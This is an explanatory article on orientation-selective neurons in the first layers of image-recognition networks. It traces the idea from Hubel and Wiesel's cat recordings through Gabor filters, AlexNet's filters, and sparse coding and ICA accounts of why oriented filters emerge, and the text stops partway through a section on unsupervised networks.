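# Orientation-Selective Neurons in Early Vision Layers and the Informal Matching of Activations to Image Properties

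## What it means for a neuron to respond to orientation

An orientation-selective neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that gives a larger output for edges or stripes at some angles than at others. Such neurons appear in the first layers of networks that recognise images. These networks pass a picture through a series of calculating steps, called layers, and output a category such as "cat" or "fire engine". A training procedure adjusts the numbers that govern these steps, using a large collection of pictures with known categories, until the network's answers are mostly right. Because nobody sets these numbers by hand, people have to find out afterwards what the individual units compute. The field that tries to do this is called interpretability.

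Oriented edges were among the first things researchers recognised inside these networks, partly because neuroscientists had found cells that respond to them in cats' brains half a century earlier. People therefore knew what to look for. In their course notes *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) describe the study of single neurons as one of the field's early lines of work, and write that its most common question is which input makes a neuron fire most strongly.

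### From pixels to an activation

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one for each picture element, or pixel: 0 for black, 1 for white, fractions for the greys. A colour image is three such grids, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network, the kind at issue here, works through small windows on these grids. Each neuron in the first layer has a filter, which is a little grid of weights, say 3 by 3. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. It then adds one further number, the bias, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. That last step is rectification. With weights $w_{ij}$, pixels $p_{ij}$ and bias $b$, the whole calculation is

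$$a = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,p_{ij}\Big)$$

and $a$ is the neuron's activation at that position. The network slides the filter along and repeats the sum with the same weights and bias, so one filter yields a map of activations covering the whole image. Usage varies on what to call all this. As Feucht and Bau note, some researchers call the filter with its map a "channel" and keep "neuron" for a single position in the map. The broader usage is the handier one for this subject: a neuron is one filter together with its activations at every position.

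A neuron's receptive field at one position is the region of the image that can affect its activation there. In the first layer, this is the patch under the filter. A second-layer neuron with a 3×3 filter takes as input a 3×3 block of first-layer activations, each of which depends on its own 3×3 patch of pixels. If the filters move one pixel at a time, these patches overlap and together cover 5×5 pixels. Receptive fields keep growing with depth, and the features that neurons respond to become more complex, as Lindsay (2020) points out in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*.

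A filter with three identical rows, each (−1, 0, 1), measures how much brighter the right side of a patch is than the left, because each row subtracts the left pixel from the right one. The table gives the filter's output on seven patches, first with no bias and then with a bias of −2.

| Patch | Rows, top to bottom | Weighted sum | Activation, bias 0 | Activation, bias −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
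| Vertical edge, light on the right | (0,0,1), (0,0,1), (0,0,1) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Diagonal edge | (0,0,1), (0,1,1), (1,1,1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Horizontal edge | (0,0,0), (1,1,1), (1,1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical edge, light on the left | (1,1,0), (1,1,0), (1,1,0) | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Even light | (1,1,1), (1,1,1), (1,1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dim vertical edge | (0,0,½), (0,0,½), (0,0,½) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| One light pixel | (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (0,0,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

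The first three patches show orientation selectivity, with the activation dropping from 3 to 2 to 0 as the edge turns from vertical to horizontal. The light-on-the-left patch also has a vertical edge, but the neuron outputs 0 because rectification turns −3 into 0. Detecting both kinds of vertical edge requires another neuron with the signs of the weights reversed.

Of the last two patches, the dim vertical edge produces a lower activation than the strong diagonal edge, so a single activation cannot separate angle from contrast. The lone light pixel has no orientation but still produces an activation of 1. A bias of −2 reduces the activation to zero for both patches and for the diagonal edge. The resulting neuron is much more selective than the first one, although their weights are identical.

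Without the bias, this filter is only loosely tuned. On a smooth ramp of brightness whose steepest direction makes an angle φ with the horizontal, its weighted sum is proportional to cos φ. This relationship is the neuron's tuning curve, which plots its activation against one property of the stimulus. A 10° tilt reduces the response by about 1.5 per cent, and a 60° tilt only halves it.

### The Gabor filter

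Larger filters have room for more structure, and the usual description of an oriented one is the Gabor filter, a striped pattern that fades out from its centre. In two dimensions its formula is

$$g(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2 y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\psi\right)$$

$$x' = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta, \qquad y' = -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta$$

The cosine draws the stripes and the exponential fades them. Five parameters set the pattern:

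- θ turns it. The angle is that of the line running across the stripes, so θ = 0 gives vertical stripes.
- λ is the width of one full cycle, a positive stripe plus a negative one.
- ψ is the phase, which shifts the stripes under the fading. At ψ = 0 a positive stripe sits in the middle and the filter suits a light bar. At ψ = ±90° the boundary between a positive and a negative stripe sits there, and the filter suits an edge.
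- σ sets how far the pattern extends before it fades, and so, together with λ, how many stripes are visible.
- γ sets the shape of the faded patch. Below 1 it stretches the patch along the stripes, which makes the filter stricter about angle.

The 3×3 filter is a crude member of this family. With θ = 0, λ = 4 pixels, ψ = −90° and σ large enough that the fading is negligible, the formula gives −1, 0 and 1 across every row.

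"Orientation" here means the angle of an edge or a set of stripes inside the receptive field. In writing about vision, the word can also mean the way a whole object faces, such as whether a car is seen from the front or the side. "Pose" is the better word for that, and Lindsay uses it. The two are largely unrelated at this level. A neuron that responds to vertical edges will be active on a door frame, a tree trunk and the leg of a cow, but its activation at the leg doesn't indicate which way the cow is facing. The angle itself can also cause confusion, because a stripe turned through 180° looks the same, while an edge turned through 180° has its light and dark sides swapped. The filter above gives 3 for one of these edges and 0 for the other.

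### Orientation-selective cells in the cat

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore in 1958. They projected small light and dark spots onto the cat's retina while an electrode picked up a cell's firing and a loudspeaker made it audible. They had reason to expect spots to work because small spots were good stimuli for cells in the retina. Hubel and Wiesel (1959) also mention in their first joint paper that, in freely moving cats, small spots often produced brisk responses in cortical cells that hardly responded to light over most of the visual field.

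In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalled that he and Wiesel got very little for about a month. Then they recorded from one cell for nine hours, and after three or four fruitless hours it fired rapidly as they were pushing a glass slide with a black dot on it into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint, sharp, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded to that line only within a narrow range of orientations. The two spent months worrying that an optical artefact was fooling them. Hubel thought anyone should be convinced by the fact that neighbouring cells, recorded in sequence along the same electrode track, had different best angles. A flaw in the optics of the eye would presumably have favoured the same angle for all of them.

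Hubel and Wiesel (1962) give the fuller account in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, which covers 303 cells from forty anaesthetised cats. They define a cell's receptive field as the region of retina, or of the visual field, over which one can influence its firing. Neural network researchers borrowed the term directly. Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 of the cells as "simple", meaning that they have separate excitatory and inhibitory regions with straight, parallel boundaries between them. The effects of light add up within a region and cancel between opposing regions. They could map these regions with small spots of light, and from the map they could usually predict roughly how the cell would respond to any other shape.

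That is very nearly a description of a filter with positive and negative weights. For 17 of the simple cells the map had just two regions side by side, and the best stationary stimulus was an edge lying exactly along the boundary. Even light did next to nothing, as with the 3×3 filter, whose weights add up to zero, and a line at 90° to the best angle was equally without effect wherever it fell. Exchanging light and dark turned excitation into suppression, followed by a burst of firing when the light went off. (A network neuron looking at a still image has no "off", so it just outputs zero.)

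The cells were much more selective for orientation than the toy filter. For cells with a narrow central region, a tilt of more than 5–10° usually greatly reduced or abolished the response. The mapping was also less complete than the total of 233 cells suggests, because Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of them mainly with moving stimuli. They listed these cells separately for that reason and allowed that closer study might have shown some were not simple.

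They called the remaining 70 cells "complex". A complex cell is just as selective for angle but much less sensitive to position. One of them responded to a vertical edge anywhere within a region about 16° of visual angle across. Spots often had no effect on these cells, and even when spots could map a receptive field, the map did not predict how the cell would respond to a line or an edge.

Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme to explain both types. Cells in the lateral geniculate body, the relay station between retina and cortex, have round receptive fields. A simple cell would receive input from several of these cells whose receptive fields have centres along a straight line, so it would respond best to a line at that angle. A complex cell would receive input from several simple cells with the same preferred angle but slightly different positions, so it would respond to a line at that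 angle in any of those positions. They called these proposals "obviously tentative" and had no direct evidence of the connections. Six years later, in *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1968) reported very similar classes of cell in monkeys, on average more sensitive to orientation than those in cats.

### From the cat to the network

In 1980, as Lindsay recounts, Kunihiko Fukushima turned the tentatively proposed wiring scheme into a working model, the Neocognitron. Its "S-cells", named after simple cells, apply the same grid of weights at every location of the image. Its "C-cells", named after complex cells, each combine several S-cells that share a preferred feature but differ in location. The model repeats this pair of steps, with each round taking the previous round's output as its input. Modern convolutional networks follow the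 same plan. They apply filters, rectify, and then often take the largest activation within each small neighbourhood of the map, which is called max-pooling. If a vertical edge shifts by a pixel, the largest activation in the neighbourhood may well stay the same, so the pooled output has some of a complex cell's tolerance of position.

So network researchers inherited the terms "receptive field," "tuning" and "selectivity," and with them an expectation about what a first layer should contain. That expectation seemed to come true when they looked at the first-layer filters of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and saw striped patterns much like Gabor filters.

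Lindsay points out that designers deliberately built several similarities to the visual system into these networks, so a real test of the comparison needs matches that nobody engineered. Local receptive fields and pooling therefore don't count as evidence. Orientation selectivity is better evidence because the design fixes a filter's size but leaves its weights to training, and nothing in the design requires the weights to form stripes. However, according to Lindsay, studies that compared network units with real neurons in detail found similar size tuning but different orientation tuning. Someone who already knows that early vision consists of edge detectors also risks seeing one in any filter with a light side and a dark side.

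### Two claims

People have drawn two claims from this history and often treat them as one. The first is that neurons in the early layers of image-recognition networks respond to orientation, meaning that a change in orientation changes their activation. To support this claim, researchers have to rotate an edge or a set of stripes while keeping contrast, position and spacing the same, and observe the activation rise and fall. They have since measured the effect with selectivity indices. The claim can be true even if other properties also affect the activation, as they plainly do for the 3×3 filter.

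The other claim, which is much stronger, is that a neuron can be understood by finding the image property that goes with its high activations, such as vertical edges. If "vertical-edge neuron" is to be an explanation, it should let someone predict the activation from the image and also tell from the activation what was in the image. For the 3×3 filter with no bias, the label lets someone predict the activation tolerably well at the top of the range, where a full-contrast edge of the right polarity gives 3. It works badly lower down, since a diagonal edge can give 2 and a dot can give 1. With the bias at −2, the same label fits much better. Whether a label is right therefore depends on the neuron's whole range of activations, and the inputs that excite it most are a small sample that makes the label look more accurate than it is.

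For years, people matched neurons to image properties informally, by looking at the pictures and choosing a word. Concept-based methods, which score such a word against example data, came later. Hubel and Wiesel had already run into the difficulty with their complex cells. When mapping with spots failed, they had to try shapes until one worked and then describe the cell by that shape. They warned that this risks making the best stimulus seem more or less complicated than it is. Researchers face much the same problem with a neuron deep in a network, because its weights apply to the activations of other neurons rather than to pixels. Hubel and Wiesel were reassured that they could imagine how simple cells might combine to produce the complex behaviour. They had to guess at those connections, but in a network anyone can read them directly.

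## First-layer weights viewed as pictures

The quickest way to examine a first-layer neuron is to display its weights as an image. Each weight multiplies the red, green or blue value of one pixel, so an 11×11 filter on a colour image has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, the same as the number of values in an 11×11 colour patch. Weights can be negative but pixel values can't, so the weights must be shifted and rescaled first. Usually zero becomes mid-grey, positive weights lighter and negative weights darker. If the red, green and blue weights are alike, the picture is grey and the neuron responds only to brightness. The picture looks red wherever the red weights are positive and the green ones negative.

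The picture also has an exact meaning. If $w$ is the list of weights and $p$ the list of pixel values, measured from mid-grey, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_k w_k\,p_k \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|p\|$$

where $\|p\|$, the square root of the sum of the squared values, is a measure of the patch's overall contrast. The two sides are equal only when the patch is a positive multiple of the filter. So among all patches of equal contrast, the one that excites the neuron most looks just like the filter. The 3×3 edge filter with rows (−1, 0, 1) comes out as a dark column, a grey column and a light column, which is a picture of a vertical edge with the light on the right.

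The picture doesn't show the bias, so the two versions of that neuron, with biases of 0 and −2, look identical. It usually doesn't show the overall strength of the weights either, because people tend to rescale each filter separately, which makes a filter with tiny weights look as vivid as one with large weights. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) rescales AlexNet's filters this way to bring out their colours.

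None of this works from the second layer on. A second-layer filter has one grid for every first-layer neuron, which may mean 64 or 96 grids instead of three, and its weights multiply the activations of those neurons. One could try to multiply the weights through both layers to get a single large filter on pixels. That would be correct if there were no rectification in between. With rectification it can go badly wrong. Suppose two first-layer neurons have weights $w$ and $-w$ and no bias, and a second-layer neuron adds up their activations. If the first neuron's weighted sum is $s$, the other's is $-s$, and the total is

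$$\max(0,s)+\max(0,-s)=|s|$$

The second-layer neuron therefore responds to an edge whichever side is light, but its multiplied-through picture is $w + (-w)$, which is blank. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of such neurons in the second layer of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google.

### AlexNet's filters

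In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton printed all 96 of AlexNet's first-layer filters, each 11×11×3. They briefly described the set as a variety of frequency- and orientation-selective filters and coloured blobs. Frequency here means how closely a filter's stripes are packed.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton split their network across two graphics processors, with 48 first-layer filters on each, and the two halves exchanged activations only at certain layers. The filters on one processor became largely colour-agnostic and look grey in the pictures, while those on the other became largely colour-specific. This happened in every run, whatever the random starting weights, although which processor had the colour-specific filters could change. The researchers attributed this specialisation to the restricted connections between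 the halves.

The repetition is some evidence that the pattern is not an accident of the starting weights, which it might be if it appeared in only one set of 96 pictures. But the paper gave no measure of how colour-specific either half was and no tuning curve for any filter. "Orientation-selective" was a judgement by eye. That judgement is fairly safe for the clearly striped filters, because a weighted sum with striped weights has to be larger for stripes that line up with them than for stripes that cross them. It is less safe for the blobs, because any blob that isn't perfectly round has a best angle, and nobody had said how lopsided a blob must be to count as selective.

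The colours of the blobs do not look arbitrary either. The 2022 *Tour* applied principal component analysis to 3.1 million ImageNet patches, each the size of an AlexNet filter. This technique finds the pattern along which the patches vary most, then the pattern that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The top 15 patterns include two colour dimensions, and AlexNet's colour filters largely follow them, though this comparison was also made by eye.

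### Using the pictures to redesign a network

A year after AlexNet, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used pictures of filters to look for faults. They saw that AlexNet's first layer had filters for very fine and very coarse patterns but few for anything in between. Some filters were "dead", with hardly any visible structure. While training their own network, they noticed that a few first-layer filters had grown much stronger than the rest, so they capped the strength of every filter.

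They found another fault in the second layer, using their own method of projecting activations back to pixels. The second-layer patterns showed aliasing, which they attributed to the stride of 4 in AlexNet's first layer. The stride is the number of pixels a filter moves between one position and the next. If a neuron's weighted sum rises and falls every 5 pixels as its filter slides across fine stripes, the sum goes through 4/5 of a cycle between samples, and the samples are the same as those from a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels. The second layer therefore can't distinguish the fine stripes from the coarse ones. With a stride of 2, the samples are close enough together to distinguish them.

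Zeiler and Fergus therefore reduced the filters from 11×11 to 7×7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The new first layer had more distinctive filters and fewer dead ones, and the network made fewer mistakes. The table gives error rates for single networks on ImageNet's validation images. A top-5 error means the right category was not among the network's five best guesses.

| Network | First-layer filters | Stride | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
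|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as Zeiler and Fergus replicated it | 11×11 | 4 | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Redesigned network | 7×7 | 2 | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Redesigned network with larger middle layers | 7×7 | 2 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

The drop from 18.1 to 16.5 per cent does not prove that they had diagnosed the filters correctly, because they changed several things at once. Besides the filter size and the first-layer stride, the new network had a stride of 2 in the second layer and full connections in the middle layers, where AlexNet's were sparse because of the two processors. Any of these changes could account for part of the gain. Even the first-layer stride has two effects, because halving it gives four times as many positions at which to compute each neuron. Later layers would then receive a finer map even if the filters had not improved. The last row of the table also shows a further gain of half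 a point from a change that left the design of the first layer alone. To isolate the cause, someone would have to train a network for each change separately. The episode does show that looking at filters can lead people to a better design, but not that they understood the old one.

### Two families and their opposites

Olah and colleagues looked at many more networks and reported that the first layer of every one consisted mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors, which respond where one colour meets a nearly complementary one, such as blue and yellow. In InceptionV1, the two families together make up 85 per cent of the first layer, according to *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, a summary of their article in the newsletter Dynamically Typed. The figure depends on where people drew the boundaries between families. Olah and colleagues call the families ad hoc and admit that they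 spent only a few minutes on many of the neurons in the five layers they sorted.

"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" also reports that the network's filters fit their families less neatly than those of other networks, and calls them "messy" for lack of a better word. The paper suggests that the training signal, which starts at the output and works backwards, had not reached the early layers very well, but acknowledges that there was no way of knowing. InceptionV1 is older than some of the techniques that now make deep networks easier to train.

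Gabor filters almost always come in pairs, with one the negative of the other. The two filters aren't redundant, because rectification makes each neuron output zero for the edges that the other responds to. Neurons in the next layer can then add the two outputs.

### How closely the filters match Gabor functions

The usual way to measure how closely a learned filter resembles a Gabor function is to fit a Gabor function to its weights and then compute the correlation between the two grids. Bertoni, Citti and Sarti (2019), in *LGN-CNN*, did this for two small networks they had trained on greyscale photographs. One was an ordinary convolutional network, and the other had an extra single-filter layer in front, imitating the lateral geniculate body between retina and cortex. The mean correlation was 71.62 per cent for the ordinary network and 93.50 per cent for the one with the extra layer.

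The lower figure is the relevant one for most networks, and it isn't very high. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in the weights that the fitted function explains, so a correlation of 72 per cent means the function explains only about half of it. The higher figure comes from the network with the extra layer, where Bertoni, Citti and Sarti fitted Gabor functions to each filter after combining it with the single filter in front. Combining them may have raised the correlation by smoothing out irregularities in the weights. The combined filter is also only an approximation of what the neuron computes, because there is a rectification between the two layers.

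They also compared the shapes with those of cells in a macaque's visual cortex. The ordinary network's filters tended to be wider across the stripes and shorter along them than the monkey's cells. A filter with longer stripes responds to a narrower range of angles, so this difference affects orientation selectivity, the property that the comparison with the brain is supposed to explain. In the network with the extra layer, the proportions were much closer to the monkey's.

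Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, repeated the exercise with a deeper network, again with a single-filter layer in front, and got a mean correlation of 92.61 per cent for the 48 best-fitting filters out of 64. Some of the 64 had more complicated shapes, neither striped nor blob-like, so the average for the whole layer must be lower. A Gabor function with adjustable position, angle, width, length, frequency, phase and strength will also match even a random 7×7 grid to some extent. The fits gave an angle for each of the 48 filters, and the angles were spread quite evenly, with no large gaps. When the team removed the layer in front, round blobs appeared among the oriented filters.

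*Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) trained several networks whose early layers could learn only Gabor functions. The networks came close to standard accuracy on several datasets and sometimes exceeded it. The restricted version of AlexNet learned edges, bars and blobs of various sizes, much like the original's. (A Gabor function with very wide stripes is a blob, because the pattern fades before the second stripe begins.) So Gabor functions are sufficient for a good first layer. But the other layers had trained along with the restricted filters and could adapt to them. In a network trained without this restriction, the later layers may rely on the parts of the filters that Gabor functions miss.

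### Whether the same filters recur

People often say that all image networks learn the same first layer. The largest test of how similar filters are is by Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, who collected more than 1.4 billion 3×3 filters from 647 public models, covering 11 tasks and 71 training datasets. They counted each 3×3 grid separately, so a first-layer filter on a colour image contributes three. To compare shapes, they divided each grid by its largest absolute weight and applied principal component analysis, which yields nine basic patterns. Every grid is a weighted sum of these nine (plus the average grid). For two groups of filters, they then compared how the coefficients of each pattern were distributed, and added up the differences:

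$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i \hat a_i\;\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{sym}}(P_i\,\|\,Q_i)$$

Here $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the two groups' distributions for pattern $i$, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{sym}}$ is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. The weight $\hat a_i$ is the share of the total variation that pattern $i$ accounts for.

By this measure, filters are broadly similar across tasks and kinds of image, from natural scenes to medical scans. Most of the differences came from what Gavrikov and Keuper call degenerate layers, in which many filters are close to zero or near-copies of each other. Retraining a network from different random weights also changed the filters little. $D$ stayed below 0.00053 for ResNet-9, a small network, and below 0.026 for MobileNetV2.

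Most of this evidence isn't about first layers, so it supports a universal first layer less strongly than it appears to. The collection contains 21,436 layers from 647 models, so at most about 3 per cent of them are first layers, and models with larger first-layer filters, like AlexNet's 11×11 ones, don't contribute a first layer. When Gavrikov and Keuper separated the layers by depth, they found that classification models differ from one another in their first layers as well as their deeper ones, contrary to the prevailing opinion. Two networks can also have the same distribution of coefficients without having any filters in common.

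More recent work has tried to name each of the recurring filters. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) starts from eight "master key filters", obtained by clustering the filters of ConvNeXt-based networks. In these networks, each spatial filter works on the map of a single neuron, and a separate step mixes the neurons. Each filter is therefore a single grid that can be printed at any depth, but beyond the first layer the picture shows what the filter does to a map of activations rather than to an image.

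Lindeberg and his co-authors describe the eight filters without Gabor functions. Their models first smooth the input, replacing each value with an average of the values around it, weighted by a bell-shaped curve, and then take differences between neighbouring positions. A left-to-right difference gives a vertical-edge filter, of which the 3×3 edge filter is a crude example. They found that the idealised filters were a good qualitative match for the learned ones and could replace them with very good results. The replacement is stronger evidence than the match because it tests what the filters do, not only how they look. The work also makes the Gabor fits somewhat less convincing. On a small grid, a smoothed difference and a Gabor function with one light and one dark stripe are hard to tell apart, so a high correlation with one is no reason to reject the other.

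### The first layer of a vision transformer

A vision transformer is a newer kind of image network that cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and lets the patches exchange information from the first layers on. Ordinary filters produce this list. *Vision Transformer Visualization* (2022) explains that each number comes from applying one filter, as large as the patch and with three colour grids, to that patch. One of its illustrations overlays the results of 768 such filters for a single patch. The numbers can be negative because this step has no rectification.

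Researchers could print these filters directly, as Krizhevsky and his colleagues did, but they have tended to print the filters' principal components instead. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, shows the top components and describes them as resembling "plausible basis functions" for the fine structure of a patch. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a survey, shows the first 28 components beside AlexNet's 96 filters.

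That comparison is misleading about single neurons, because each component is a blend of many filters. Suppose a layer has four filters, each the sum of a vertical grating and a slightly weaker horizontal one, with all four combinations of plus and minus signs. Each filter looks like a plaid, but the first two principal components are a clean vertical grating and a clean horizontal one. A reader who saw only the components would conclude that the layer had separate neurons for vertical and horizontal stripes, when all four respond almost equally to both. The components show which patterns the layer as a whole can distinguish, and it may well be able to distinguish orientations even if none of its neurons is selective for one.

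Convolutional networks also have a version of this problem. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as combinations of a larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. One feature in InceptionV1's second layer responded fairly cleanly to brightness gradients. Olah and colleagues had been unable to classify the neuron most involved in this feature. That neuron also contributed to features for colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns.

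Training matters for transformers as well. *Quick ViTs* (Nordström et al., 2025) shows the first 16 components for DINOv2, a training method that learns without category labels, and DeiT III, which uses them. The two sets looked qualitatively different, and the difference persisted in the paper's modified transformers, which were built to handle mirrored and quarter-turned images consistently. So even the components, which are easier to match than individual filters, don't always recur.

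### What the weights leave out

A first-layer convolutional neuron's weights and bias determine its activation for every possible image patch, so one could calculate its whole tuning curve without running the network on any photographs. But the patch that matches a filter perfectly may never occur in a photograph. Real images are full of blurred edges, corners, textures and stripes at slightly wrong angles, and a neuron with a striped filter may be active on these far more often than on patches that resemble the filter. If its bias is negative enough, it may hardly ever be active. Determining how often the neuron is active, and on which patches, requires a collection of images as well as the filter.

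The picture also doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the neuron. Gavrikov and Keuper point out that a filter with weights near zero produces almost nothing and can be discarded, and such a filter is easy to spot unless someone has rescaled the weights for display. Other dispensable neurons are harder to see, because a filter can have clear stripes even if another filter does nearly the same job or the second layer gives the neuron's activations almost no weight.

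## Why learning from natural images produces oriented filters

AlexNet developed its striped filters while learning to classify photographs, but similar filters appear in networks trained for other purposes, and even in models trained only to represent patches of photographs. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, treat Gabor-like first layers as an established finding across a wide range of settings. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reports that the early layers of transformers also became sensitive to oriented edges during training. The paper's test compared how a whole layer groups images with how an orientation-tuned system would group them, so it doesn't show that single neurons were selective.

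If the task doesn't matter much, the filters are probably oriented because of the images. But photographs differ from random noise in many ways, and only some of those differences lead to filters like AlexNet's.

### Pairwise statistics

The simplest regularity in photographs is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. The covariance of two pixels measures this tendency. It is the average product of their brightnesses after subtracting the mean of each. Principal component analysis uses only the covariances of all pairs of pixels.

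Suppose the statistics are the same at every position, which is roughly true of photographs because the camera could as easily have pointed a little further left. The covariance of pixels $m$ and $n$ then depends only on their separation, and we can write it as $c(m-n)$. Take a row of $D$ pixels and join its ends to make a ring. A principal component is a pattern that the table of covariances merely rescales when it multiplies the pattern. A wave with $k$ cycles around the ring has this property:

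$$\sum_n c(m-n)\,e^{2\pi i k n/D} \;=\; e^{2\pi i k m/D}\,\sum_r c(r)\,e^{-2\pi i k r/D}$$

where $r = m-n$. The sum on the right is the same for every $m$, so the wave comes out unchanged except in size. The principal components are therefore sinusoids, equally strong all along the row. Real patches have borders, so the result is only approximate for them, but Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, show that the leading components of ImageNet patches do oscillate across the whole patch and look quite different from AlexNet's filters.

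In two dimensions these sinusoids are gratings, so they have an orientation but no particular location. Even the orientation isn't fully determined, because if vertical and horizontal gratings account for equal shares of the variation, a plaid made from the two accounts for the same share.

Rescaling the components to have equal variance, which is called whitening, removes even the preference for some gratings over others. Every pattern of a given strength then has the same variance, whether it fills the patch or sits in one corner. If photographs followed a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, there would be nothing more to learn, because means and covariances describe a Gaussian completely. Learning localised filters requires either higher-order statistics, which involve more than two pixels at a time, or a further constraint on the filters. One such constraint,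 a small filter size, keeps AlexNet's filters within 11 pixels but doesn't explain why many of them fade out before the border.

### Sparse coding

Bruno Olshausen and David Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images*, required that a few patterns should be enough to describe any one patch. They wrote a patch $I$ as a sum of patterns $\phi_i$ with coefficients $a_i$, and looked for the patterns and coefficients that minimise

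$$E=\sum_{x}\Big(I(x)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

where $x$ runs over the pixels. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many patterns, and λ sets how much error is worth accepting to avoid one. A simple choice for the penalty is $S(a)=|a|$. If coefficients of 1 and 0 describe a patch as well as 0.71 and 0.71 do, the first pair costs 1 and the second 1.41. A penalty on the squares would be 1 for both.

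Learning alternates between two steps:

1. With the patterns fixed, find the coefficients that minimise $E$ for each patch.
2. With the coefficients fixed, change each pattern slightly in the direction of its coefficient times the part of the patch that the reconstruction missed, averaged over many patches.

A further rule controls the size of the patterns. Without it, the patterns could grow while the coefficients shrank, which would lower the penalty without making the description any sparser.

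The patterns started out random and ended up localised, oriented and selective for a range of stripe widths, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. An intuitive explanation is that one striped pattern at the right place and angle can describe most of a short edge in the corner of a patch, whereas a model using sinusoids needs many of them, and they have to cancel out everywhere else in the patch.

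These patterns are not quite filters, since they are things to add up rather than weights to multiply pixels by. In one special case the difference disappears. If the patterns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the penalty is $|a|$, and negative coefficients are ruled out, then the first step has the exact solution

$$a_i=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_x \phi_i(x)\,I(x)-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Big)$$

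This is a first-layer neuron with filter $\phi_i$ and a bias of $-\lambda/2$, so the penalty acts like the negative bias that made the 3×3 edge detector more selective. When there are more patterns than pixels, the patterns can't all be at right angles to each other, so their coefficients compete. Once one pattern has accounted for an edge, a slightly tilted neighbour gets a small coefficient or none, even if it matches the edge nearly as well. The filters in an ordinary convolutional layer don't compete in this way.

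### Independent component analysis

A year later, Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski (1997) stated their result in their title, *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes Are Edge Filters*. They looked for filters whose outputs are statistically independent, meaning that one filter's output doesn't help predict another's. Their method squashed each output into a fixed range and adjusted the filters' weights until the outputs carried as much information as possible.

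Ricci and colleagues set out a later form of independent component analysis (ICA). It first whitens the patches $x$, and then looks for the filter

$$w^*=\underset{\|w\|=1}{\arg\max}\;\mathbb{E}\;G(w\cdot x)$$

where $G$ measures how far the outputs are from a Gaussian distribution. One classic choice is the excess kurtosis, which for outputs with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average fourth power minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian, positive for outputs that are mostly near zero and occasionally large, and negative for outputs that bunch around two extremes.

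Looking for non-Gaussian outputs finds independent sources because mixing sources makes them more Gaussian. For example, suppose two independent numbers are each 0 nine times out of ten and otherwise 3.16 or −3.16. Plotted against each other, they have a variance of 1 in every direction, so principal component analysis can't distinguish one direction from another. The excess kurtosis is 7 along either axis but only 3.5 along the diagonal between them, so ICA finds the axes. In photographs, an edge at a particular place and angle is like one of these numbers because it is absent from most patches and strong in a few.

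Sparse coding and ICA are nearly equivalent when there are as many patterns as pixels and the reconstruction has to be exact. Only one set of coefficients then reproduces a given patch, and each coefficient is the output of a linear filter. Sparse coding then amounts to choosing filters with sparse outputs, which is ICA with a particular assumption about how the independent sources are distributed. The two methods differ when there are more patterns than pixels. Wu, Rockwell and colleagues (2021) explain in *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* that sparse coding yields mostly Gabor filters when there are no more patterns than pixels, but adds corners, curves, crosses and round centre-surround shapes when there are many more.

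### Unsupervised networks judged by their filters

In the 2000s, researchers began treating oriented filters as a test for networks that learn without category labels. If such a network, trained on patches of photographs, had edge detectors in its first layer, they took this as a sign that it had learned something sensible and perhaps brain-like.

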